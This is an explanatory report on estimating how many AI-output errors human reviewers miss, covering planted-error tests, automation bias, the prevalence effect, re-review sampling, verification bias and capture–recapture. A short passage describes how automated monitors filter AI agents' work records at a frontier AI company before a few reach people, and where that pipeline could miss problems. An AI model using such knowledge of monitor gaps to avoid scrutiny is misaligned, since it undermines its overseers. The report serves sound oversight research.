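Tests of this kind seem to be rarer outside medicine. Law students in a study by Worledge and colleagues caught most of an AI assistant's mistakes, but those mistakes occurred naturally rather than being planted. Liu and colleagues planted errors in legal text, but tested an AI agent on them rather than people. We know even less about how many errors people catch when they review AI-written code or decisions about benefits.

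### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, can lower the catch rate of even a very skilled reviewer. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors in the outputs she checks properly and none in those she takes on trust. If she checks only half of the outputs, her catch rate is 40%, and more training in spotting errors won't raise it above 50%.

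Researchers can measure automation bias by showing people correct and incorrect advice and comparing how they do. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues did this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggested rating was correct, radiologists at every experience level chose the correct one about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose the correct rating only 20% of the time, and the most experienced 46%.

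Something similar may happen to software developers. Ghanem cites a controlled study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

But people do not always defer to machines. In an experiment by Loconte and colleagues, participants too often overruled a mostly accurate lie detector. The study by Bedi and colleagues also gives some reason for optimism. In 37 further reviews, software flagged source sentences that the summary had probably left out. One might expect clinicians to focus on the flagged sentences and neglect the rest.

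The published averages suggest that the clinicians caught omissions the software had missed about as often as they caught omissions without any software. The software flagged 56.7% of the omissions and missed 43.3%. The clinicians found about half of the omissions it missed, or 22.3% of the total. They also highlighted about two-thirds of the omissions it had flagged. Overall, their own catch rate rose from 50.4% without the software to 60.3% with it, though with three clinicians the increase could be chance (p = 0.08).

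The headline result of that study is higher, at 79%, because it counts an omission as covered if either the clinician or the software highlighted it. This is the right measure of what reached the reviewer's attention, but it is too high as a catch rate because it includes omissions that only the software highlighted. Clinicians may not have bothered to mark what the software had already marked, however.

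A planted-error test reflects automation bias only if reviewers trust the material as much as they do in normal work. The radiologists in the study by Shen and colleagues checked ordinary hospital reports, so their catch rates don't measure deference to AI. The physicians in Biro's study reviewed AI drafts, and deference may explain some of their misses, but busy physicians could also overlook errors in a colleague's draft. A tester could separate these two causes by giving all reviewers the same drafts and telling half the reviewers that a colleague wrote them.

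### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools among other objects in pictures resembling luggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

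One explanation is that people stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. Another comes from signal detection theory. Suppose every output makes the reviewer somewhat suspicious, usually more so if it is wrong, and she rejects those that raise her suspicion above a threshold. At one threshold, she catches 80% of errors and rejects 10% of correct outputs. If half of the outputs are wrong, eight out of nine rejections are justified. If only 1% are wrong, about one rejection in 13 is justified, and she will probably learn to ignore her milder suspicions.

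If the reviewer raises her threshold until she rejects only 1% of correct outputs, her catch rate falls from 80% to 42%, assuming that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong outputs. She is still just as good at telling right outputs from wrong ones. She would therefore catch 80% of the errors in a test where half of the outputs are wrong, but only 42% in her usual work.

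Planted errors are often far more common than real ones. Half of the reports that Shen and colleagues used contained errors, as did four of the 18 drafts in Biro's experiment. Shen and colleagues chose this proportion to get precise results from a small sample, and they warn that their rates do not describe routine practice.

The paper compares its test with 800 real reports that nobody had yet verified, in which an AI model found 117 genuine errors. It calls this an overall error rate of 14.6%, but that counts only the errors the model caught. The model caught 84% of the planted errors in the test. If it did equally well on the real reports, they contained about 139 errors, or 17 per 100 reports, which is still far fewer than the 64 per 100 in the test.

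A tester can avoid the problem by planting errors at a realistic rate, but this requires a lot of reading. At a rate of 1%, a test with 100 errors needs 10,000 outputs. At the pace of Shen's radiologists, one person would need about 300 to 540 hours to read them. Spreading the planted errors over many reviewers and several months of ordinary work is more practical. Even then, if 1% of outputs already contain natural errors, planting errors in another 1% doubles the number that reviewers encounter.

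The strength of the effect is uncertain for people reading text, because Wolfe's volunteers were searching pictures. A lawyer who checks every citation against a database has little opportunity to stop early. The effect is probably strongest when reviewers skim for anything that looks odd.

### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Even at a realistic rate, planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than an AI's own. Ghanem, who writes about software in which AI models both build and check the code, proposes a ratio that puts a number on the difference:

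*ρ* = miss rate on the AI's own errors / miss rate on independently planted errors.

If *ρ* is 1, the planted-error test gives the right catch rate for live use. If *ρ* is above 1, reviewers miss a larger share of the AI's errors than the test indicates.

There is good reason to expect a ratio above 1, because the cases that confuse the AI may also confuse the reviewer. Suppose an office handles 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard cases, and the AI makes 20 errors in the easy cases and 180 in the hard ones. The reviewer misses 20% of the errors in easy cases and 60% in hard ones, so she misses 4 and 108, or 56% of all 200 errors. If a tester plants 100 errors in each group, the reviewer will miss 20 and 60, or 40% of the planted errors. Her catch rate is 60% on the test but 44% on the AI's real errors, and *ρ* is 1.4.

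In general, if *e* is the AI's chance of making an error in a given case and *m* is the reviewer's chance of missing it, the share of cases in which an error gets through is

mean(*e*) × mean(*m*) + Cov(*e*, *m*),

where the covariance, Cov(*e*, *m*), is positive if the two tend to struggle with the same cases. In the example, the first term is 4% and the covariance adds another 1.6 percentage points. The covariance can also be negative. If an AI mostly makes blunders that any professional would notice, a test with subtle planted errors will understate the catch rate.

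Hardly anyone has measured *ρ* for human reviewers, because that requires finding the natural errors they missed, for instance by rechecking items they passed. The closest evidence concerns AI reviewers. Fox and colleagues had a language model score pairs of clinical notes that were identical except that one contained an error. The model failed to prefer the correct note about 6% of the time when the researchers had constructed the error, and about 17% of the time when the error came from a separate collection that physicians had curated. So the failure rate can differ nearly threefold depending on how people write the errors.

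They also tried their methods on real notes from commercial AI scribes. One method had flagged 25% of the test notes from which they had removed a fact and 2.7% of the intact ones. It flagged 52% of the real notes with a confirmed omission and 22% of those in which an earlier check had found nothing wrong. The first rate was higher on real notes because they typically lacked several facts rather than one, which gave the method more chances to flag each note, and not because it had become better at spotting omissions. A human reviewer might also send back a real document because of one error while missing two others, and this would count as a success in a study that counts documents rather than errors.

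Shen and colleagues' data allow a small comparison of how often people catch planted and genuine errors. Their second set had 100 reports from two other hospitals, and 50 of those reports had failed quality control because of genuine errors. One resident caught 62% of the 60 errors and one attending radiologist caught 72%. In the first set, residents had caught 36% to 53% of the planted errors and attending radiologists 66% to 70%, so the genuine errors appear to have been no harder to catch. But someone had already caught these genuine errors, and errors that slip past quality control are probably harder to spot.

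Omissions are especially difficult to plant. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, and only 71 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. A reviewer who reports no omission may be right if the fact is still in the note, and unnatural wording may give the omission away.

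Designers can also misjudge how serious a planted error is. *RadMatch* (2026), a benchmark for evaluating radiology reports, inserted only errors that were meant to be clinically significant. Four radiologists who did not know this marked 71% of the invented findings as insignificant. A reviewer who lets such a finding stand may have noticed it and decided it didn't matter. Testers should therefore have independent experts grade the planted errors beforehand, and should report the catch rate for serious ones separately.

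### Reviewers who know about the test

People may work more carefully when they know someone is watching (the Hawthorne effect), and Shen and colleagues say this may have led them to overestimate the radiologists' catch rates. The radiologists also saw similar kinds of error repeatedly, so they could learn what to look for.

Some features of an experiment tend to lower the catch rate. Biro's physicians were not writing to real patients, so a careless reply could not hurt anyone. Shen's radiologists could not consult the images, and they had to read 100 reports that they had no reason outside the study to care about. The safest design is to tell reviewers that tests take place but not when. Because any item might be a test, they have a reason to take care with all of them, though their catch rate may then be higher than it was before the tests began.

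No AI company appears to have published a planted-error test of its own human reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) uses Anthropic's disclosures to show how selective human review there has become. Each week, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' work, AI systems filter and summarise the flagged records, and people read about 50 of them. The filtering should make problems more common among those 50, which would weaken the prevalence effect. The summaries could increase automation bias, because reviewers see an AI's account before forming their own view. A planted-error test of this process would have to insert errors before the monitors run, because a test that added them only to the 50 records people read would leave out everything the monitors and filters had missed.

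## How can uncaught errors be estimated in live use?

A planted-error test measures how reviewers handle errors written for the test. An office can estimate how many of the AI's own errors reviewers miss in ordinary work by rechecking a sample of the outputs they passed, having two people review the same outputs separately, or waiting to see which errors come to light. The number of missed errors is the unknown part of the catch rate's denominator.

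### Rechecking a random sample

Suppose reviewers see 10,000 AI outputs in a month, each with at most one error. They catch 200 errors and pass the other 9,800 outputs. An expert then thoroughly checks 500 of the passed outputs, chosen at random, and finds 10 errors, or 2%. If 2% of all 9,800 are wrong, the reviewers missed about 196 errors and caught 200 out of 396, or about 51%.

With *C* catches, *P* passed outputs and *x* errors in a re-review sample of *n*, the calculation is

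estimated misses *M* = *P* × *x*/*n*, and catch rate = *C* / (*C* + *M*).

The expert could easily have found 6 or 15 errors in a different sample of 500 outputs. For 10 errors in 500, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions that works well with small counts, runs from 1.1% to 3.6%. That implies 107 to 357 missed errors and a catch rate of 36% to 65%, so the office still can't tell whether its reviewers catch most errors. If the expert checked 2,000 outputs and found 40 errors, the interval for the catch rate would be 43% to 58%, about half as wide for four times the reading.

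SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, regularly checks its payments this way. Chohlas-Wood (2026) explains in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* that every state draws a random sample of recipient households each month. Auditors re-examine the files, interview the recipients again and collect new information. In the 2024 fiscal year, a payment counted as an error if it was wrong by more than $56. From October 2027, states with an error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits themselves.

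The new interviews matter because a file may not show a job that the applicant never mentioned. Chohlas-Wood simulates an AI tool that flags discrepancies before payment, and assumes that the tool can't detect unreported income. An auditor who only reread the file would also have trouble detecting it. The audits count only the errors left after a state's own checks, so calculating a catch rate would require a log of the errors staff corrected earlier.

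### When the second checker is wrong too

The calculation so far treats the expert as infallible. Suppose instead that she finds a share *d* of the errors in her sample and wrongly flags a share *g* of the correct outputs. If she flags *x* outputs out of *n*, the number of real errors in the sample is about

*t* = (*x* − *gn*) / (*d* − *g*).

The table applies this to her 10 flags in 500 outputs.

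| Share of errors she finds | Share of correct outputs she flags | Real errors in the sample | Estimated misses | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10 | 196 | 51% |
| 60% | 0% | 16.7 | 327 | 38% |
| 100% | 1% | 5.1 | 99 | 67% |
| 60% | 1% | 8.5 | 166 | 55% |

The office can remove most of the false flags by asking another expert to confirm each one, since there are only ten. It has no equally easy way to find the errors that the first expert overlooked, so in practice rechecking will more often make the catch rate look too high than too low.

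An AI model can do the second check at scale if someone measures its mistakes. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a checker built on GPT-5 over 2,500 published papers about AI and found an average of 4.66 apparent mistakes per paper that had passed peer review. People examined 316 of these and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. The team also planted 90 errors in copies of its own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If those figures held for every paper, the real average would be 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60, or about 6.5 mistakes. But the planted errors may have been easier or harder to find than real ones, and the 316 examined mistakes came only from papers with at least one apparent mistake that looked serious.

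The same correction can rest mostly on assumption. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) adjusts counts of reported AI incidents for errors made by the software that sorted them into 20 risk categories. Nobody had directly measured what share of the AI-harm incidents the software found in 16 of those categories, so the model starts from a guess of about 1% for each. At that value, each correctly sorted incident stands for about 100, and a guess of 2% would halve the total. The correction also can't recover incidents that nobody reported.

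The definition of an error can greatly change how many errors a checker finds. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited 565 notes that three commercial AI scribes had written from consultations. AI passes proposed possible errors, and a panel of AI models then tried to refute them. The team reran part of the refutation step with the same model and evidence, changing only the instruction. The model upheld 9.3% of the proposed errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one.

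A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 errors that the strict panel had accepted, but also judged all nine of the rejected errors they reviewed to be genuine. The panel had rated those nine as important, so they weren't typical rejections. Still, the panel was reliable when it reported an error and much less so when it didn't. An office that rechecks passed outputs under a lenient standard, while its reviewers work to a strict one, will count as misses many things the reviewers never regarded as errors. It should apply one written standard to both catches and misses.

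### When errors are rare

A random sample of passed outputs can contain no errors even when some passed outputs are wrong. If a share *r* of them is wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no errors is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate when a sample has no errors. For a sample of 500, that limit is 0.6%.

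*Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) gives a limit of 0.23% for 1,600 clean documents, slightly above the 0.19% from this rule. The higher figure matches a two-sided interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance above the limit instead of 5%.

Small limits can still allow many misses. Suppose reviewers catch 50 errors in 100,000 outputs, and a sample of 1,600 passed outputs is clean. There could still be about 187 misses, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 21% to 100%. To show that reviewers catch at least half of the errors, the office would need about 6,000 clean outputs. To show that they catch 90%, it would need about 39,000. (The rule gives 54,000, but a sample this large covers so much of the pile that fewer are enough.)

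An office can save some reading by sampling more heavily where it expects errors, if it scales up the results for each group separately. Say the 9,800 passed outputs consist of 1,800 long ones and 8,000 short ones. The expert checks 250 of each and finds 9 errors in the long ones and 1 in the short ones. The estimate is 1,800 × 9/250 plus 8,000 × 1/250, or about 97 uncaught errors. Treating the 500 as a single random sample would give an estimate of 196.

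### The elusion test

American litigants have used such samples for years. Each side in a lawsuit must hand over its relevant documents, and there may be millions to search, so lawyers narrow them down with search terms or machine learning. An elusion test checks a random sample of the documents left behind, called the null set, to estimate the share that are relevant, called the elusion rate.

In July 2023, Philip Favro ruled on such a test in a patent case, where a federal court in Illinois had appointed him to handle document disputes. His *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* says that Deal Genius, one of the companies, had checked 2,397 documents from its null set and found two relevant ones. That is an elusion rate of 0.08%, far below 2%, his example of a benchmark the parties might agree on. But the null set had grown to 662,502 documents,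 so he estimated that about 530 relevant ones remained. The 95% interval runs from roughly 150 to 2,000. The company had produced 54 documents in that round, so it had probably left out more relevant documents than it handed over.

Favro also doubted the test because a new search term later turned up 28 relevant documents, none of which were in the sample. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the sample covered only 0.4% of the null set. A random sample of that size would miss all 28 about nine times in ten.

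Grossman and Cormack argue that an elusion rate is uninformative by itself. If 1% of a collection is relevant, a reviewer who marks every document irrelevant has found none of the relevant documents, yet the elusion rate is only 1%. Similarly, if an office reports that only 1% of its approved AI outputs contain errors, its reviewers may have caught none, because the AI may have made errors in only 1% of outputs to begin with.

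The other problem is that an elusion test may sample only what the software set aside. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives a hypothetical collection of 5 million documents. Reviewers mark 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and the software leaves 4 million unread. A sample suggests that 80,000 of the unread documents are relevant, so the lawyers appear to have found 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. Samples from the other two piles suggest that only 225,000 of the documents marked relevant were relevant, and that reviewers wrongly rejected 300,000 others. On these estimates, the lawyers found 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

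Something similar happened in a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave. A 24-person team reviewed documents that machine-learning software had selected for it. The software reported that the process had found 100% of the relevant documents, because a sample of the documents it had discarded contained no relevant ones. An expert then checked a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how anyone had classified the documents. By that measure, the process had found 64%. Reviewers had rejected relevant documents that the software had shown them. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that a generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents in the same collection of 45,004.

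Judges in lawsuits over Uber and over insulin prices have refused to accept validation based only on an elusion sample, according to an ACEDS article by Douglas Forrest. Forrest has advised the plaintiffs in both, and plaintiffs usually benefit from stricter tests, but his arithmetic is sound.

Grossman and Cormack recommend sampling every pile, for example 400 documents that reviewers marked relevant, 400 that they rejected and 1,600 that the software never showed them. An expert then judges the shuffled documents without knowing which pile each came from, because that knowledge influences people's judgements. The same design would suit AI oversight in which automated monitors decide what people see. Sampling the records that people read and cleared would reveal human misses, and sampling the unread records would reveal what the monitors missed.

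### Verification bias

Many organisations investigate every output that a reviewer rejects and hardly any that a reviewer passes. A catch rate calculated from the investigated cases alone will be too high. In the first example, the office confirmed 200 catches and found 10 misses in a sample of 500 of the 9,800 passed outputs. Counting only those 10 misses would give a catch rate of 200 out of 210, or 95%, instead of the 51% estimated by scaling the sample up to all passed outputs.

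Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when doctors order a definitive test, such as a biopsy, mostly for patients whose first test was abnormal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer:

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer found | Estimated cancers among all patients in the row |
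|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 66.7 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan had detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans. In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction that applies the cancer rate among the biopsied patients in each group to the whole group. Biopsies found cancer in 50 of 75 patients with abnormal scans, so about 66.7 of all 100 patients with abnormal scans had it. Biopsies found cancer in 5 of 40 patients with normal scans, so about 50 of all 400 patients with normal scans had it. By this estimate, the scan detected 66.7 of 116.7 cancers, or 57%.

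For AI review, let *R* be the number of outputs that reviewers rejected and *P* the number they passed. If the office has checked *r* of the rejected outputs and found *y* real errors, and has checked *n* of the passed ones and found *x*, then

catch rate = (*R* × *y*/*r*) / (*R* × *y*/*r* + *P* × *x*/*n*).

The re-review sample is the special case in which the office has checked every rejected output. Checking some rejected outputs is worthwhile anyway, because otherwise a reviewer's false alarms would count as catches.

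The correction is very sensitive to the number of misses found. Cronin and Vickers keep everything else in their example the same and change only how many of the 40 biopsies after a normal scan find cancer:

| Cancers found after a normal scan | Corrected detection rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

A change in one patient out of 500 can move the corrected detection rate by more than ten percentage points. One published study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected rate of 100% because nobody with a negative result turned out to have the disease. One such patient would have reduced it to 70%. If good reviewers leave few errors to find, an office that rechecks only a few dozen outputs will have the same problem, and it should publish the uncertainty interval along with the estimate.

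The correction also assumes that only the reviewer's decision affected which outputs got a second look. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* notes that results are further biased when doctors also use other information about patients to decide which ones to check again. Suppose an office rechecks 40 of 400 passed outputs because customers complained about them, and finds 5 errors. Applying that error rate to all 400 gives an estimate of 50 misses, but if complaints are a good sign of trouble, the other 360 outputs may contain hardly any errors. The corrected catch rate would then be too low.

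### Two independent reviewers

Two people can estimate how many errors they both missed by comparing what each found. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, credits this method to the mathematician George Pólya. Suppose two reviewers read the same AI outputs without consulting each other. One finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second reviewer therefore found half of the 60 errors the first reviewer found. If she also found half of all the errors, her 50 are half the total, so there are about 100. Together the reviewers found 80 different errors, which leaves about 20 that neither found. The first reviewer's catch rate is then about 60%, the second's 50%, and the pair's 80%.

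If the reviewers find *n*₁ and *n*₂ errors, with *k* in common, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *k*.

Biologists use the same formula to count animals, by marking those they catch and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a later catch, so the method is called capture–recapture. For small counts, researchers often use a version by Douglas Chapman, as in *Hepatitis A surveillance*, a study of how many cases of the disease two reporting systems had recorded:

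*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*k* + 1) − 1.

Chapman's version gives about 99 errors in the example, with a 95% interval from 84 to 115. Between 4 and 35 errors would then have been missed by both reviewers.

That interval covers only chance variation, and the estimate can be wrong by much more. Suppose the outputs also contain 100 omissions that neither reviewer could notice without checking the source. The reviewers still find 60 and 50 errors, with 30 in common, and the formula still gives a total of 100. The true total is 200, so the first reviewer's catch rate is 30% instead of 60%, and the pair's is 40% instead of 80%.

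A milder version of this happens whenever some errors are harder than others. Say each reviewer finds 70% of 80 easy errors and 10% of 120 hard ones. Each will find about 68 errors, with about 40 in common, and the formula gives roughly 115 errors when there are 200. If *u* and *v* are the two reviewers' chances of finding a given error, the estimate is the true total multiplied by

mean(*u*) × mean(*v*) / mean(*uv*),

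which is below 1 if both tend to find the same errors. The opposite happens if reviewers divide the work, with one concentrating on citations and the other on numbers. They will then have few errors in common, and the formula will exaggerate the total.

### How well capture–recapture has worked

Software engineers have tested capture-recapture on documents with a known number of defects. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) used inspections of eight requirements documents by software professionals at NASA. For each document, they formed every possible team of a given size from its inspectors, estimated the number of defects from the overlap in what the team members found, and compared the estimate with the known number.

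The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the formulas was accurate enough. The best one for three inspectors was typically off by more than 27%. With four or five, the typical error of the best models was between 5% and 16%. Some of the "known" defects were those people found later in development, so the real totals may have been higher and the estimates less accurate than they looked.

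Briand and colleagues recommend a formula called the jackknife, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, if *k* inspectors find *S* different defects, and *F* of them were each found by only one inspector, the estimated total is *S* + *F* × (*k* − 1)/*k*. The estimate rises with *F* because many defects with only one finder suggest that everyone missed others. If four inspectors find 80 defects, 32 of which were each found by only one inspector, the estimate is 80 + 24 = 104.

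*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, likewise reports that software doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions, which leads to underestimates. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a 2004 review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, found many evaluations but called for more experience of applying the method in practice.

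Epidemiologists use capture–recapture to estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from official records, and dependence between sources is a problem for them too. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that the hospital doctors who enter a diagnosis in one French database are often the people who report the case to another. A case in one database is then likely to be in the other, which makes the estimated total too low. Researchers can't detect this dependence with only two sources, so the review recommends at least three, but it found only one study that had used three. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* describes the same problem in Norwegian records of deaths at work, where a doctor may report a death after learning from the police or labour inspectors that it was work-related.

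The formula would work poorly on AI incident databases, and nobody seems to have published such an estimate. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both collect news reports, so a case that never made the news is likely to be in neither. If one database held six cases of some kind of harm and the other held three of the same six, the formula would put the total at six, however many cases had gone unreported. A third list would not help much if it also relied on public reports. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that its counts depend on who publishes and that people seldom report controls that work.

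*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applied capture-recapture to the output of automated classifiers. In a sample of 2,000 markets, a keyword search flagged 49 and a search by meaning flagged 56, with 30 flagged by both. Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of about 91, with an interval from 78 to 104, so the two searches together missed about 16. The paper uses this estimate to diagnose the searches rather than to count the markets, because both searches probably overlooked some of the same ones.

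People and language models may also miss the same things, and comparing their results can't rule this out. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), people and models screened papers for a literature review, producing nine selections. Of the 316 papers found to be eligible, seven appeared in only one selection, which was always a human one. But nobody checked the papers that all the original workflows had rejected, so the study can't show how many eligible papers both the people and the models missed.

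A related method estimates the chance that the next observation will reveal a new kind of failure. Alan Turing and I. J. Good showed that this chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If 12 kinds of failure have each occurred once in 2,000 AI sessions, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is about 0.6%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) calculates upper limits on this chance that remain valid however long testing continues. The method helps testers decide when to stop, but it counts only failures that a person or an AI judge recognises.

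### Waiting for errors to come to light

An office can also track the outputs that reviewers passed and count the errors that emerge later through complaints, corrections or accidents. Cancer screening programmes do this with interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings in people whose last result was normal. If screening finds 60 cancers and another 20 appear before the next round, the apparent detection rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%.

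That figure can be too high or too low. Some of the 20 cancers may have started after the screening, so nobody missed them. Other cancers may have been visible at the screening but grown too slowly to cause symptoms before the next one, so they are not among the 20. With AI outputs, the main danger is that errors never surface, because a wrong document, unlike a cancer, doesn't usually get worse until someone notices.

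Suppose 30 errors come to light within six months among the 9,800 outputs that reviewers passed in the first example. Counting only these errors as misses, the catch rate appears to be 200 out of 230, or 87%. The estimate from the re-review sample was 196 misses and a catch rate of 51%, so only about 15% of the estimated misses had surfaced.

The true share of errors caught can be far smaller. Publishers had acted on fewer than 2% of the biomedical papers in which Topaz and colleagues found fabricated references, even though anyone could have looked up the references.

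An office that has measured the share of misses that surface can use it to correct later counts. If 45 errors surface from another month's outputs, also within six months, the estimated number of misses is 45/0.15, or about 300. The 15% is uncertain because it rests on the ten errors in the re-review sample, so the number of misses could be from about 160 to 540. The 15% will also change if customers start to complain more readily, or if the AI makes fewer fabrications and more omissions, so the office should re-review a new sample from time to time.

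An output that drew no complaint may still be wrong. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of a needle test for breast cancer, accepts only tissue examinations as verification. It treats patients whom doctors had only followed up as unverified rather than healthy. An office can likewise treat outputs without complaints as unchecked and check a sample of them.

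No published study appears to combine a log of the AI errors reviewers caught in ordinary work with a random recheck of the outputs they passed. This combination would be the best starting point for most offices because it needs the fewest assumptions. The other methods are more useful where the data they need already exist or where two people already review every output.

| Method | What it assumes | What it costs | Likely effect if the assumption fails |
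|---|---|---|---|
| Re-review sample | The sample is random and the second checker finds every error | 500 careful checks for an interval of 36% to 65% in the example, and thousands if errors are rare | Catch rate looks too high if the checker overlooks errors |
| Correction for verification bias | Among passed outputs, those checked are no more likely to be wrong than the rest | Little if the office already records its checks and the number of outputs passed | Catch rate looks too low if complaints decide what gets checked |
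| Two independent reviewers | Finding an error is no more likely for one reviewer if the other has found it | A second full review of the outputs covered | Catch rate looks too high if they share blind spots, too low if they divide the work |
| Four or more reviewers | The formula allows adequately for some errors being harder to find | At least four full reviews | Catch rate usually still looks too high, but by less |
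| Follow-up of passed outputs | Missed errors surface within the period, or a known share of them does | Months of waiting and a reliable record of complaints and corrections | Catch rate looks too high, often by a lot |

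## Which base-rate data are needed, and who could supply them?

Every method of estimating missed errors starts from a count of the outputs that people reviewed. Organisations seldom publish this count, and anyone making one must first decide what to count.

### Three denominators for the same harms

Santoro describes three possible denominators for medical AI. The first is the model output, which includes every risk score and alert the software generates, whether or not a clinician sees it. The second is the AI-assisted decision, a documented case of a clinician responding to the software's recommendation. The third is the patient encounter, any visit or stay during which an AI system is running, even if the clinician doesn't know about it.

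Suppose two hospitals each record 20 harms to patients involving AI in a year (all the numbers are invented).

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | 20 | 20 |
| Model outputs | 8 million | 2 million |
| AI-assisted decisions | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Patient encounters with AI | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Harms per million outputs | 2.5 | 10 |
| Harms per 10,000 decisions | 2 | 1 |
| Harms per 10,000 encounters | 5 | 5 |

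Hospital B looks four times as dangerous as Hospital A per output, half as dangerous per decision and equally dangerous per encounter. Hospital A has more outputs because its software recalculates each patient's risk score more often. If the software did this twice as often, Hospital A's rate per output would halve, but its patients would be no safer. A hospital or vendor that chooses its own denominator can therefore choose one that makes its system look safer.

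The AI-assisted decision is the closest to the right unit for a catch rate. Suppose 1% of Hospital A's outputs are wrong. If clinicians respond to 100,000 outputs and catch 600 of the 1,000 errors in them, their catch rate is 60%. Dividing the same 600 catches by all 80,000 errors gives 0.75%, because most of the errors were in outputs that nobody read. The second figure matters if unread outputs trigger actions by themselves, but it is a poor measure of the clinicians' performance. The encounter is too coarse a unit, because a clinician may catch one error during a hospital stay and miss two others.

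Santoro says most electronic health records don't log AI-assisted decisions as a separate category, though better logging could fix this. He also warns that even a clean rate of bad outcomes per decision wouldn't show that the AI caused them. Showing that would require a comparison with unassisted care. A catch rate is less demanding in this respect because it depends on whether the output was wrong, which an expert can often judge without knowing what happened to the patient.

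Nobody collects the number of hiring decisions that AI shapes, and people sometimes mistake the number of users for it. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants. This is a share of companies rather than of decisions, so it can't serve as a denominator for either discrimination or its detection.

### A question precise enough to answer

The question "Do reviewers catch AI errors?" does not specify which reviewers, which errors or what period. Mengesha and colleagues propose a standard form for questions about AI harm, called SORT: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The subject (S) is whoever or whatever is at risk, the opportunity (O) is what exposes them to the harm, the risk event (R) is the harm to count, and the timeframe (T) is the period. They modelled SORT on PICO, a format that doctors use to frame clinical questions.

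A clinic that uses AI to draft replies to patients could ask:

Of the AI-drafted replies that contain an error (S) and that a clinician reviews before sending (O), how many go out with the error uncorrected (R) each quarter (T)?

The answer is the number of misses, and the first half of the question defines the denominator.

The share of reviewed replies that go out wrong depends on both the AI's accuracy and the clinicians', so it can't replace the catch rate, which is the share of erroneous drafts that clinicians catch. It is easier to measure, though, because the clinic only has to check a sample of what it sent. Suppose the AI makes errors in 100 of 1,000 drafts and clinicians catch 60, so 40 replies go out wrong. After an update, the AI makes only 50 errors per 1,000 drafts, but the clinicians have come to trust it and catch 15, so 35 replies go out wrong. Patients are slightly better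 off, but the catch rate has fallen from 60% to 30%. A clinic that relies on its clinicians to stop a rare but dangerous error would want to know about that fall.

Mengesha and colleagues then grade the evidence for each estimate in four tiers. In Tier 1, the analyst reads the number directly from an authoritative source, such as official crash filings. In Tier 2, the analyst combines partial sources, and in Tier 3, experts give a plausible range. In Tier 4, the analyst gives no estimate because the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree. They consider this a valid finding because it shows that the data don't exist. They place only as much confidence in the final answer as in its weakest part.

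For catch rates, the tiers might look like this.

| Tier | Evidence for a catch rate |
|---|---|
| 1. Direct measurement | The office's log of catches and a re-review sample from the same period |
| 2. Combined sources | The office's log of catches and an error rate that someone measured for the same tool elsewhere |
| 3. Expert judgement | A range from people who know the tool and the work |
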